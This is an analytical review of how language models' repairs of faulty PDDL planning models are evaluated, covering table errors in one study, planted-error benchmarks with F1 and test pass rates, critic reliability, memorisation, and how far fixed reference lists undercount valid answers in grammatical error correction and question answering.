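If an edit had to restore the deleted facts themselves, the score shows that GPT-4 almost never made the repair the experimenters had in mind. That rule would reject an edit that starts a package at its destination, but it would also reject one that puts a spare truck at a convenient depot, which many people would find sensible. If facts of the same kind were enough, GPT-4 nearly always changed something else, and a reader can't tell what. In either case, the score doesn't support a comparison with Logistics-simple.

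Leaving out public Logistics has a small effect on the overall results, raising GPT-4's joint rate from 24 to 27 per cent on unsolvability and from 47 to 51 per cent on executability. It matters much more for H6, which depends on this comparison.

The other public domain in the test has a similar weakness. Caglar and colleagues call it Barman, but their results are for Barman-simple, a version they had modified themselves.

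### Totals that don't match their rows

Hypothesis H5 was that adding a search would help, but Caglar and colleagues report that the language model alone outperformed both combined methods. However, the printed totals for the choosing method don't match the sums of the figures for the five domains. The published conference version has the same mismatch.

Each cell below gives the number of sound edits, followed by the number that were also reasonable:

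| Task and language model | Alone | Choosing, printed total | Choosing, sum of the domains | Ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsolvability, GPT-3.5 | 276 / 9 | 194 / 39 | 413 / 42 | 237 / 29 |
| Unsolvability, GPT-4 | 399 / 136 | 198 / 78 | 464 / 81 | 270 / 56 |
| Executability, GPT-3.5 | 174 / 53 | 170 / 32 | 254 / 86 | 73 / 62 |
| Executability, GPT-4 | 493 / 264 | 170 / 110 | 258 / 164 | 375 / 278 |

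The domain figures are probably correct. In the choosing method, the search finishes before the language model is involved, so the number of problems with a sound edit should be the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 except in Roomba, where they faced different problems. The domain figures follow this pattern. For unsolvability, the two models' figures are identical in four domains and differ by 51 in Roomba, so the printed totals, which differ by 4, can't be sums of these figures.

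There are smaller errors elsewhere. For GPT-3.5 alone on Logistics-simple, the entry for sound edits is 89 out of 89, but the next column counts reasonable edits out of 75, and the printed total of 276 is correct only if 75 is used. For ranking with GPT-4 on executability, three of the domain entries for sound edits are the same as GPT-3.5's, which looks like a copying mistake. The total of 375 matches the denominators in the neighbouring column, so it remains in the table above.

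In the printed totals, the language model alone has the most sound edits in all four rows. In the domain sums, it leads only for GPT-4 on executability, and the choosing method leads in the other three rows. This removes most of the support that the soundness results gave to the claim that the language model alone did better.

Even the printed totals only weakly supported the claim for reasonable edits. GPT-3.5 produced more reasonable edits with ranking than alone on both tasks. With the domain sums, choosing was its best method on both, with 42 reasonable edits against 9 on one task and 86 against 53 on the other. GPT-4 did best alone on unsolvability, with 136 reasonable edits against 81 and 56 for the other methods. On executability, ranking was slightly ahead, with 278 against 264. The results for H5 suggest that the search helped the weaker language model, and that whether it helped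 the stronger one depended on the task.

The poor results of choosing with GPT-4 on unsolvability are harder to explain. Choosing produced 63 reasonable edits in Travel, against 66 for GPT-4 alone, but only 4 against 34 in Barman-simple and 5 against 28 in Logistics-simple. In these last two domains, the search found sound edits for only about half of the problems. Where it found some, they may all have been shortcuts, such as declaring that the drink is already in the glass. Cleaning four containers takes four added facts and declaring a drink ready may take one, so a search that starts with small edits and stops early would tend to collect the shortcuts. Caglar and colleagues don't report how many lists contained a reasonable option, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 chose badly or had no reasonable option to choose.

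They recommend adding a plan validator, a program that checks whether a plan works, to the setup that uses only a language model. For GPT-4 on unsolvability, the validator would have removed the 165 unsound edits. The number of reasonable edits would have stayed at 136 unless the model was allowed to try again.

### An unstated criterion

The language model has to propose the "most reasonable" edit, but the prompts don't include the rules. A model that proposed an express bus from city A to city C lost the point because it didn't guess that services should run only between neighbouring cities. An answer marked wrong could therefore mean that the model had no idea what is sensible, or that it had a different sensible idea.

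Caglar and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that mentioned how easy the changes would be to carry out, and the dissertation gives the sound and reasonable counts for this prompt in a separate table. They wanted to measure how likely a change is in the real world. Ease is closer to that, but it still doesn't imply the rule about neighbours. A bus company might find a direct service from A to C just as easy to start as one from B to C, and better for business.

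A prompt that stated the rule Caglar and colleagues had in mind would have been a more useful comparison. If GPT-4 had then scored close to 100 per cent, its earlier errors would have come from the rule being missing from the prompt. If it had still scored 24 per cent, it would have been unable to apply the rule even when given it. The published scores do not distinguish between these two failures.

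Caglar and colleagues acknowledge some of these limitations. They decided for themselves which changes were reasonable, tested only a few language models and considered only added facts. They hoped to run user studies, and to test tasks where the likelihood of a change can be measured, for instance because the cost of each action is known. They designed the domains so that certain changes "would be clearly recognized as more reasonable", but had not asked anyone else whether they agreed. This hardly matters for dirty glasses, since few people would prefer a drink that appears from nowhere, but it matters more for buses.

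### An earlier, more negative study

Gragera and Pozanco reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Exploring the Limitations of using Large Language Models to Fix Planning Tasks*, also from 2023. They gave the March 2023 version of ChatGPT twenty problems from four standard planning domains. They had made each problem unsolvable by deleting one to three random facts from its starting state. ChatGPT had to write a new starting state, and a planner tested whether the resulting problem had a solution.

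ChatGPT repaired 10 of the 20 problems: all five about stacking blocks, four of the five about a robot carrying balls between rooms, one of the five about delivering packages, and none of the five about mixing drinks. In the delivery problems, it sometimes restored the missing fact but deleted the positions of the packages. In the drinks problems, it kept using kinds of fact that the domain didn't define.

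Gragera and Pozanco also deleted one effect from an action and asked for a corrected domain. Only 3 of 20 answers made the problem solvable, and 16 were not valid input for the planner.

When the researchers described the damaged domains in ordinary English, ChatGPT supplied the missing effect in all four cases, for example that somebody who picks up a block is then holding it. When they asked ChatGPT to write the English description of a damaged domain, it usually described the intact one, and they had to remove the effect by hand. In the formal language, it repaired none of the five damaged block-stacking domains. A language model may therefore be able to identify what is sensible and still fail to turn this into a sound edit.

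The English answers had problems too. For the drinks domain, ChatGPT listed nine effects to add, but only one was needed because the domain already had the other eight.

Gragera and Pozanco concluded that the language models of the time offered little help with repairing planning models, while Caglar and colleagues found them surprisingly competent. Their results for repairing starting facts are similar. ChatGPT made 50 per cent of the problems solvable in Gragera and Pozanco's test, and GPT-3.5 did so for 57 per cent in the other. The first figure comes from only twenty problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. ChatGPT also had the harder task, because it had to rewrite the whole starting state and could damage facts that had been correct. The conclusions seem to differ mostly because Caglar and colleagues also tested GPT-4, while only Gragera and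 Pozanco included damaged actions.

Gragera and Pozanco's prompt gave the language model one partial criterion for reasonableness, that the new starting state must not include the goals directly, but they reported only whether the result was solvable. Caglar and colleagues had a rule for most of their domains and scored answers by it, but did not tell the model what it was.

Later studies of language models and faulty planning models have taken other approaches. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) works through individual cases. In one, a planner determines that a task involving a microwave has no solution, and the language model identifies that no action turns the microwave on, proposes one, and writes a plan that uses it. The paper has no list of acceptable changes, and perhaps doesn't need one when the missing action is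 this obvious. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher define their repair task by plans that should work and plans that should not, which gives the checker more to test.

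## Experiments that plant an error and score its repair

Caglar and colleagues had to decide for themselves which changes were reasonable. An evaluator can avoid making that decision by deliberately damaging a working planning model and scoring repairs against the original. The judgement about what is reasonable then comes from whoever wrote the original.

### Damaging a domain

Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, planted errors in fifteen domains from a standard collection for testing planners. In each domain they picked a fifth of the actions at random and made them too permissive by deleting a condition, deleting an effect that makes a fact false, or adding an effect that makes a fact true. Then they picked a fifth again and made those actions too strict by making the opposite changes.

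They also used a planner to find test plans. A *positive plan* works in the original domain but not in the damaged one, so a repair has to make it work. A *negative plan* works only in the damaged domain, and a repair has to make it fail at the step where it fails in the original. For example, if the damage lets a robot walk through locked doors, a plan that walks it through one is a negative plan. Each domain has between 5 and 182 test plans.

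Lin and colleagues' repair program extends the one from 2023, which used only positive plans. It still looks for the smallest set of changes that satisfies every test. Negative plans matter because some damage doesn't stop any good plan from working. In one handmade example, they deleted the condition that a block must have nothing on top of it from three actions in a block-stacking domain. Every plan that worked before still worked, so the 2023 program found nothing to repair. With negative plans, the new program undid all the damage.

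### Scoring a repair

Let *G* be the set of changes that would undo the planted errors, and *P* the set of changes in a proposed repair. Evaluators usually report three scores:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the proposed changes that undo a planted error. Recall is the share of the planted errors that the repair undoes. F1 combines them and is high only if both are. The test pass rate is the share of test plans that behave correctly after the repair.

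Suppose an evaluator plants four errors in the kitchen domain:

1. The robot can go through a door without its being unlocked.
2. When the robot leaves a room, it also stays there.
3. The robot can tidy a room without being in it.
4. Tidying a room doesn't make it tidy.

There are ten test plans. In eight, the robot goes through an unlocked door and tidies the next room, which should work. In the other two it goes through a locked door, which should fail. Here are three possible repairs:

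| Repair | Precision | Recall | F1 | Test pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Undo errors 1, 2 and 3, and require that a room isn't already tidy before the robot tidies it. | .75 | .75 | .75 | .20 |
| Undo errors 1 and 4. | 1.00 | .50 | .67 | 1.00 |
| Undo error 1, and make a room tidy as soon as the robot enters it. | .50 | .25 | .33 | 1.00 |

The repair with the highest F1 fails eight tests, because it leaves the robot unable to make anything tidy. The other two pass every test, although one of them is absurd and both allow the robot to tidy rooms from a distance. The extra condition in the top row is sensible enough, but it lowers precision because the original doesn't have it.

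A repair with an F1 of 1 restores the original, so it must pass every test that the evaluator derived from the original. When F1 is below 1, almost any F1 can occur with almost any test score.

### Language models against a search program

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher ran this comparison on twelve of the fifteen domains. They tested GPT-4o and fourteen open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. One prompt gave the language model only the damaged domain and asked it to infer from the names what each action was meant to do. Another prompt also included the test plans. These are some of their averages, with the language models other than GPT-4o set to reason at length:

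| System | Sees the tests | Precision | Recall | F1 | Test pass rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search program | Yes | .69 | .41 | .49 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | No | .48 | .38 | .38 | .27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | .61 | .89 | .69 | .65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | .85 | .83 | .82 | .92 |
| GLM 5.2 | No | .93 | .83 | .87 | .82 |
| GLM 5.2 | Yes | .94 | .76 | .82 | .85 |

The search program's repairs pass every test because it keeps running until they do. They resemble the original much less than the repairs by GLM 5.2, which was released in June 2026. But GLM 5.2's repairs passed 82 per cent of the tests on average, and a repair is sound only if it passes all of them.

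The average hides a very bad result on one domain, Thoughtful, where GLM 5.2 passed .06 of the tests. That works out to one of the 17 test plans Lin and colleagues list for the domain. Fifteen of the 17 are positive plans, with an average length of 135 steps. A single leftover error in a common action can break all 15, even if the repair undoes most of the damage.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also passed only .06 of the tests on Thoughtful when it had the tests in its prompt. Since its average over the twelve domains was .92, it must have passed nearly every test in the other eleven. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher are right that .92 is no guarantee, but it is more informative to say that nearly all the failures were in one domain. The model's average F1 was only .82, so in some of the other eleven domains its repair passed nearly all the tests and still differed from the original.

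Putting the tests in the prompt raised the best pass rate from .85 (GLM 5.2 at its default setting) to .92, but did not raise the best F1, which was .87 without the tests and .82 with them. The effect on F1 differed between language models, with DeepSeek V4 Pro gaining .13 and GLM 5.2 losing .05. With only one run per domain, a gap of .05 could easily be chance. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that reasoning about many long plans at once may overload a language model. Some prompts exceeded the length limit and some answers were unreadable, and these counted as empty repairs with an F1 of zero.

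Longer reasoning also had mixed effects. Without the tests, it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's recall from .76 to .89 but cut its precision from .91 to .61. The model found more of the planted errors but also changed more things that were not broken.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher had introduced the method in *Finding Semantically Guided Repairs in PDDL Domains Using LLMs* (2025), a paper for HAXP, an ICAPS workshop on explainable planning. There GPT-4o had an average F1 of .46, just below the search program. In the newer study it scored .38 with a shorter prompt that had no worked example and didn't ask for its reasoning. That .08 drop is a reason not to read much into small differences. Scores have since improved by far more. At default settings and without the tests, the best language model released in 2025 scored .53 and the best from 2026 scored .85.

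### Errors that no test reveals

The gap between .49 and .87 overstates how much it helps to understand the names in the file, because the search program makes only the changes that the tests call for and so can't find errors they don't reveal. In the Tidybot domain, every change it made was correct (a precision of 1.00) and all 14 tests passed, but about five-sixths of the planted errors remained (a recall of .17). A language model that reads through every action can find such errors, which raises its recall.

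Precision is a fairer comparison because it covers only the changes each system made. GLM 5.2 still leads on precision, .93 to .69. The search program picks at random among the smallest repairs. Lin and colleagues point out that only one of these restores the original, so they ran the program five times on each domain.

Tidybot also shows that a perfect pass rate can mean very little. More tests would expose more of the errors, but someone must know the right answer for each one. The benchmark's evaluators have the original domain, so they can generate as many tests as a planner can find. A modeller with a real fault has no correct version of the domain to generate them from.

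Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher conclude that the two kinds of system should work together, with the language model ranking possible changes and the search making sure that the tests pass. They leave this to future work for damaged actions, though Caglar and colleagues had tried something similar for starting facts.

### Accepted without matching, and matching without being accepted

Soundness and resemblance to a reference also diverge in a related task. Rosa, Santos and colleagues, in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave a language model a correct domain file and an English description of a task, and asked it to write the problem file. They didn't plant errors, but every task had a reference file, and the model could revise its draft up to twice.

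The system accepts a draft if it passes four automatic checks and a *critic*, a model judge that compares the file with the English description. The checks are that the file is readable, that it fits the domain, that a planner finds a plan, and that a separate validator confirms the plan. Neither the checks nor the critic uses the reference. Afterwards, Rosa and colleagues tested whether the file matched the reference, meaning that it had the same objects, starting facts, goal and quantity to optimise. Objects could have different names as long as the renaming was consistent.

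These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini, which was both writer and critic, on 60 problems per set with one worked example in the prompt:

| Problems | Accepted | Matched | Accepted but not matched | Matched but not accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planetarium (three simple domains) | .583 | .417 | .200 | .033 |
| AutoPlanBench (depots, logistics, satellites) | .483 | .650 | .017 | .183 |
| PDDL 2.1 (adds time and numbers) | .733 | .067 | .667 | .000 |

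In the PDDL 2.1 set, the system accepted 44 of the 60 files, but only 4 matched the reference. In the AutoPlanBench set, it rejected 11 of the 39 files that matched.

Such a rejection is an error by the system, a false rejection, and it can do further harm because the language model then revises a file that was already right. In the AutoPlanBench set, 71.7% of the first drafts matched the reference, but only 65.0% of the final versions did. Without the worked example, the share fell from 66.7% of first drafts to 56.7% of final versions.

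The table doesn't show whether the critic or the planner caused the 11 rejections, since the planner also failed on many files in that set. The results for the simpler AutoPlanBench domains, without a worked example, are clearer. There, 11 of 57 files matched the reference but were rejected. The planner failed on only two of the 57, and every file passed the other checks on its form, so the critic must have rejected at least nine of those 11.

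Rosa and colleagues then judged 24 of the files themselves, by whether each was faithful to the English description, and compared their verdicts with the critic's:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Critic accepted** | 9 | 3 |
| **Critic rejected** | 8 | 4 |

The critic agreed with them in 13 of the 24 cases, about what chance would produce. It rejected nearly half of the faithful files and accepted nearly half of the unfaithful ones. Rosa and colleagues chose the 24 to cover different kinds of case, so the result is not an estimate of the critic's overall accuracy, but it gives no reason to trust a verdict that nobody has checked.

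Two of their examples show the critic's mistakes. In one, the description required a plan for a planetary rover that minimised the number of recharges. The file left out this requirement, and the critic accepted the file anyway. In the other, the file listed a crate as both "clear" and standing on another crate, which the critic wrongly flagged as a contradiction. In that domain "clear" means that nothing is on top of the crate, and the file matched the reference.

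### When different files mean the same thing

Rosa and colleagues state explicitly that a file isn't wrong just because it doesn't match the reference. The 40 PDDL 2.1 files that were accepted without matching probably include both real mistakes, like the missing instruction about recharges, and harmless differences in how the task is written, and the scores don't distinguish between them.

Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark, offers a better comparison for a few domains. It turns each problem file into a graph of objects and facts. Before comparing two graphs, it fills in the parts of the goal that the file leaves unstated but that follow from the rest. Two files can then count as equivalent even if one spells out more of the goal than the other.

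Rosa and colleagues ran both comparisons on files from a stronger language model, Opus 4.7. When the model was given no worked example, all 60 of its final files for the Planetarium problems were equivalent to the reference, but only 46 matched it fact by fact. If equivalence is the right standard, the stricter comparison has a coverage of 77 per cent, because it falsely rejects 14 correct files.

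On PDDL 2.1, the system accepted all 60 of Opus 4.7's files when the prompt included an example, and 13 (21.7%) matched. For GPT-5.5, it accepted 96.7% of the files, and 13.3% matched. Nobody has written an equivalence check for these domains, so the files that didn't match could be mostly right or mostly wrong. Planetarium's check needs separate code for each domain, and Rosa and colleagues could use it for only three.

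Equivalence is harder to define for a whole domain, because the actions can differ too. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, describe two measures that Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2024. One compares each action's conditions and effects with those in the reference, so it has the same weakness as F1. The other compares behaviour by testing whether plans from the generated domain are valid for problems in the reference domain. Tantakoun and colleagues note that checking plans exhaustively limits how many domains can be evaluated this way.

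They scored how similar the text was to a reference instead, partly because some files were too broken for any other measure. With one of their methods, three rounds of correction raised the share of readable domain files from 32 to 87 per cent, while similarity to the reference text fell from 79 to 73 per cent. They call this surprising, but it makes sense if the corrections fixed the files in ways that differed from the references.

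Comparing behaviour lets an evaluator accept a repair that is written differently from the original, but it solves only part of the problem. Two domains can agree on every plan the evaluator tries and differ on others, as Tidybot did when it passed 14 tests with most of its errors in place. The comparison also uses the original domain as the standard of correctness, so an equally good repair that behaves differently counts as wrong. Suppose the original kitchen domain lets a robot tidy a room that is already tidy. A repair that forbids this is sensible, but even a perfect test of equivalence would mark it as wrong because it changes which plans work.

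### Random faults and real ones

A score on planted errors predicts performance on real errors only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Lin and colleagues chose their errors at random, and the program's results depend heavily on that choice. Its average recall was .44 on the fifteen randomly damaged domains, but both precision and recall were 1.00 on three domains that they damaged by hand, with errors inspired by problems in robotics. The handmade errors were systematic, such as the same condition missing from every action that needs it, and the test plans exposed all of them. Those three domains were also simple, involving stacking blocks and carrying balls, which may explain some of the difference.

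Random errors may be unusually easy for a language model to spot, because a condition picked at random is likely to look out of place. If the action for tidying a room requires the robot to be holding a door, anyone who reads the names will notice. A person's mistakes are more likely to look right, because they looked right to the person who made them. No one has tested this on the benchmark, but if it is true, the scores are too high.

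Tantakoun and colleagues give some idea of what natural errors look like, though the errors come from language models rather than people. They asked nine language models to write roughly a hundred domains from descriptions. The conditions of actions were less accurate than the effects, probably because descriptions tend to state what an action does but not what it requires. The errors that persisted after correction included mismatched types, such as a crate where the domain requires a surface, and circular type definitions. In the benchmark of Lin and colleagues, by contrast, each round of damage includes three kinds of error, of which two change an action's effects, one changes its conditions, and none involves types.

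### Names and memory

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out one domain, MPRIME, because its designers deliberately gave it misleading names. This is fair in a study of whether language models can use names, but it also favours the models. The search program, which ignores names, had repaired MPRIME perfectly, and including that domain would have raised its average F1 from .49 to about .53. A language model that trusted the names would presumably have done badly on it.

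Outside a benchmark, names become misleading by accident, as people abbreviate, reuse old files or change their minds about what a term means. Even the word "clear", used of the crate, confused a critic, though it is standard in that domain. It is an open question how quickly a language model's repairs get worse as the names get worse.

In *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, Lutalo and Bercher studied hierarchical planning, in which the domain also has recipes for breaking a large task into smaller steps. They deleted steps from these recipes at random, each with a probability of 30 per cent. They also replaced the name of every action with a number and the name of every larger task with a code such as A7. They then gave a language model the coded recipes and a plan, and asked it to insert as few steps as possible so that the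 recipes could produce the plan.

OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 145 of 156 cases. An older search method solved 76 at its fastest setting and 57 when it had to find the smallest repair, with a limit of twenty minutes per case. o4-mini also found a smallest repair in 42 of those 57 cases. A language model can therefore find sound repairs without information about what the actions mean.

These results don't show whether the repairs were reasonable. Lutalo and Bercher counted a repair as a success if the recipes could then produce the plan, whether or not it restored the original. Nobody could have judged which of two repairs was more sensible either, because numbers had replaced the names. If one repair added the missing step "unlock the door" to the recipe for entering a room and another added it to the recipe for washing up, a reader would see only the number 7 inserted in two different places.

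Lutalo and Bercher masked the names to keep the language model from reproducing domains from its training data. Most benchmark domains come from public planning competitions, and the damaged versions that Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher used are public too. A language model that has memorized the original file can restore a missing condition without inferring why the action requires it. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher acknowledge this and say the test needs new, unpublished domains.

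Their best F1 came from the prompt without any tests, which leaves a language model with only the damaged file, its general knowledge and whatever it remembers. With this prompt, GLM 5.2 undid 83 per cent of the planted errors. Either knowing what the names mean or having memorised the files would produce such a result. The same two explanations fit Gragera and Pozanco's earlier finding that ChatGPT, when they asked it to describe a damaged domain, usually described the intact one.

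The descriptions that Tantakoun and colleagues used have a low rate of overlap with training data, according to a memorisation check that looks for matching sequences of words. A language model is therefore unlikely to have seen those descriptions, but it could still know the domains they describe. The rules for stacking blocks, for example, appear in many textbooks and code repositories.

Masking removes both the meaning of the names and the model's chance to recall the file, so a lower score on masked domains could come from either loss. A better experiment would also test each domain with new but meaningful names, for example by turning a domain about trucks and packages into one about nurses and medicines with the same structure. If a language model repaired the renamed version as well as the original, it was probably relying on what the names mean, but if its score fell to the level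 of the masked version, it had probably memorized the original file.

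## How many acceptable answers a fixed list leaves out

In the planning experiments so far, the experimenters defined acceptable answers using either a rule they wrote or a single original file, and they rarely checked how many good edits this missed. Researchers who build programs to correct learners' English have studied this problem for more than a decade, because you can usually correct a faulty sentence in several ways.

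### How coverage changes a score

Let *v* be the share of a system's outputs that are valid. Let *c* be the coverage, the share of those valid outputs that the list contains, and let *f* be the share of invalid outputs that the list accepts by mistake. The measured score is then

$$\text{score} = vc + (1-v)f$$

Here are two systems scored against a list that accepts nothing invalid (*f* = 0):

| | Valid outputs (*v*) | Coverage (*c*) | Measured score |
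|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System A | .80 | .40 | .32 |
| System B | .60 | .70 | .42 |

System A is right more often than System B but scores lower, because the list contains fewer than half of A's good answers. This could happen if A finds good but unusual answers while B keeps to the obvious ones, which somebody writing a list is likely to think of.

Low coverage alone doesn't put systems in the wrong order. The formula can be rewritten as *f* + *v*(*c* − *f*), so if two systems have the same *c* and the same *f*, and *c* is larger than *f*, the system with more valid outputs always scores higher. The order can be wrong only if *c* or *f* differs between the systems. An evaluator therefore needs to know the list's coverage for each system rather than a single overall figure.

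### Ten people correct the same essays

In *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) collected ten native British English speakers' corrections of the same 50 student essays. The ten differed even on how much needed correcting, with one making 5,560 changes and another 2,391. In a sentence that began "To put it in the nutshell", eight changed "the" to "a", one wrote "In summary" and one left the phrase alone. No two produced the same version of the whole sentence.

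Bryant and Ng then scored the people as if they were programs, by comparing each person's corrections with those of the others. They used F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives precision twice the weight of recall. Where there were several references, the scoring program used the one that gave the best result for each sentence. They did the same for the leading systems from a 2014 competition, which a team from Cambridge had won:

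| References per sentence | Average person | Cambridge system | System's score as a share of the person's |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | .459 | .282 | 61% |
| 2 | .567 | .378 | 67% |
| 5 | .673 | .482 | 72% |
| 9 | .726 | .535 | 74% |

A competent person therefore scores less than half the maximum when judged against one other competent person. Each added reference raises the score by less than the one before. The second added .108 and the ninth added .010.

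Bryant and Ng proposed dividing a system's score by the human score, which would make the Cambridge system 74 per cent as reliable as a person. But this ratio also depends on the number of references. It rises from 61 to 74 per cent in the last column, so a short list does not lower every score in the same proportion.

People agreed much more on some errors than on others. With nine references, they scored just under .90 on noun number and subject-verb agreement, where the correction is usually to add or remove an "s". They scored far lower on word choice and word order, which allow many more corrections.

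### Estimating the corrections that nobody wrote

Ten annotators are too few to show how many valid corrections exist. To estimate that number, Choshen and Abend (2018) collected 50 corrections from crowd workers for each of 52 learner sentences of at most 15 words (*Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*). They told the workers to correct only where necessary and not to improve the style.

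One of the sentences with the most varied corrections was "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease." The 50 workers wrote 44 different versions, 40 of which came from a single worker. When most answers in a sample appear only once, many more must not have appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard rule of thumb, puts the chance that the next worker writes something new at 40 in 50.

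Choshen and Abend used a more elaborate program, UNSEENEST, which researchers had developed to estimate how many variants of a gene exist, including undiscovered ones. It starts from the number of corrections that appeared once, twice, three times and so on, and estimates how many corrections there are at each level of frequency, including those too rare to have turned up. These are the averages per sentence:

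| Corrections that people write at least this often | Number of different corrections | Share of all corrections people write |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% of the time | 1.35 | 37% |
| 1% of the time | 8.72 | 58% |
| 0.1% of the time | 74.34 | 75% |
| Ever | 1,351 | 100% |

The last column gives the share of corrections a list would include if a system corrected sentences as people do. A list of the nine or so most common corrections would still miss about 42 per cent of the corrections people make, and a list of 74 would miss a quarter.

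The total of 1,351 is the least certain figure, because 50 answers contain little information about a correction that one person in ten thousand would write. It also includes some mistakes, such as "may have be prone to having such diseases". Choshen and Abend therefore asked other crowd workers whether the corrections were valid, and they accepted even the rarest ones 78 per cent of the time. Counting only 78 per cent of the total still leaves about a thousand valid corrections of a short sentence.

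A fixed list covers a smaller share of acceptable answers when the task allows more freedom. When Choshen and Abend repeated the study with people rewriting sentences in simpler English, the 111 most common versions accounted for only 42 per cent of what people wrote.

They also calculated the score of a hypothetical perfect system, which always gives a valid correction and chooses among the valid ones as people do. With 20 references per sentence, its correction matched one of them only about half the time. With two references, its F0.5 was .42, and two real systems of the time scored higher. Bryant and Ng's annotators averaged .57 with two references, so the score depends a good deal on who writes the corrections. The two real systems might not have beaten .57.

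### Why a short list rewards leaving things alone

A flawed system can outscore a perfect one by avoiding difficult phrases. Suppose a system thinks a phrase is wrong with probability *d*, and its best correction is valid with probability *p*. If it leaves the phrase alone, it gets credit when the phrase was right all along, which has probability 1 − *d*. If it makes the correction, it gets credit only when the correction is valid and also in the references, which has probability *pc*. Choshen and Abend point out that the system does better by doing nothing whenever

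$$pc < 1-d$$

Suppose a phrase is probably wrong (*d* = .7) and a correction is probably valid (*p* = .6). With a complete list, correcting the phrase gets credit 60 per cent of the time and leaving it alone gets credit 30 per cent. If coverage is .4, correcting it gets credit only 24 per cent of the time, so a model scores better on average by leaving a probable mistake in place.

Systems of the time were cautious. In one set of human references, 36 sentences had six changed words, but no system changed six words in more than five sentences. The systems changed noun number about 96 per cent as often as the references did, but replaced verbs only 15 per cent as often. This fits the incentive to be cautious, though choosing the right verb is also harder than changing a noun's number.

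Choshen and Abend tested the incentive more directly. They took one system's 100 best candidate corrections for each sentence and selected the one that scored highest against the references. When they used more references, the selected corrections changed more words.

### Fluent rewriting by language models

Language models often rewrite a whole sentence where an older system would have changed a word, so their output is further from any reference. Recent studies show that standard scores still penalise these rewrites.

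Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, compared automatic scores with people's rankings of twelve correction systems. ERRANT, a standard program that compares a system's edits with those in a reference, had a correlation of .386 with the human ranking. When two fluent sets of corrections were added, the correlation fell to −.576. Two unusual entries can shift a correlation a long way when there are only fourteen, and a measure that uses only rank order fell less, though it also became negative, from .364 to −.130. ERRANT's scores matched people's preferences in 53.8 per cent of comparisons between two traditional systems, but in 39.8 per cent of comparisons between a traditional system and one that rewrites, such as GPT-3.5.

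In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, a mixture of people and language models judged 1,730 corrections that differed from the reference, all made by a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on learners' essays. The judges preferred GPT-4o's correction in 35.61 per cent of cases and the reference in 26.24 per cent, and considered the two equally valid in 38.15 per cent. They therefore rated 73.76 per cent of the unlisted corrections at least as good as the reference. The share of acceptable corrections may be higher, since a correction can be worse than the reference and still be acceptable.

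In the same study, GPT-4o may have gained coverage as well as accuracy from its extra training. The training used corrections from the same collection as the main test, so the model could learn the annotators' habits along with better grammar. Its ERRANT score rose from .459 to .660. On IMPARA, which uses no references, its score rose only from .756 to .777, and on Scribendi, which also uses none, it fell from .684 to .519. The three scales aren't comparable, and the paper describes weaknesses in both of the scores that use no references, but one would expect this pattern if much of the ERRANT gain came from *c* and not from *v*.

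### Questions with more than one right answer

Question answering has the same problem in a simpler form. A completely correct answer to "Name three cities in Europe" can have no city in common with the reference answer. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, call such an answer *alternative-correct*, one of eight classes in their scheme. They gave language models about 1,000 questions from multiple-choice tests, without the options, and had people classify the answers.

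They also tested CAP, their own scoring method. It turns the question and each answer into a statement, then uses a language model to estimate whether the reference statement implies the system's statement and the other way round. These are the results for GPT-4o, with CAP scores out of 100:

| Class | Meaning | Answers | Average CAP score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Exact | The same as the reference | 111 | 97.3 |
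| Equivalent | The same meaning in other words | 268 | 78.8 |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also right | 235 | 31.6 |
| Overinclusive-valid | Right, with true additions | 213 | 40.3 |
| Partial | Only part of what the question requires | 37 | 35.6 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Right, with false additions | 6 | 36.6 |
| Invalid | Wrong | 123 | 25.7 |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference or the question | 6 | 18.2 |

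Alternative-correct answers should score as high as exact ones, but on average they scored below partial answers. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they averaged 26.8, while wrong answers averaged 38.8. This happens because the scoring compares each answer with a single reference. Jupiter and Mars may both be right answers to a question about planets, but neither implies the other.

Older methods did worse. On a separate set of answers that a language model wrote to fit the eight classes, CAP scored an alternative-correct answer above an invalid one in 73 per cent of comparisons. BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, did so in 37 per cent.

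Human labellers put 827 of GPT-4o's answers in the four classes that are fully right, and 235 of these were alternative-correct. Even a grader who recognised every paraphrase of the reference would therefore have a coverage of only 72 per cent, assuming that the overinclusive-valid answers all contain the reference answer. The same calculation gives 70 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 81 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The systems would stay in the same order, but GPT-4o's lead over Gemini would shrink from 30 percentage points to 16. Each answer had only one human label. Coverage may be higher on other tests, because multiple-choice questions probably allow unusually many alternatives once the options are removed.

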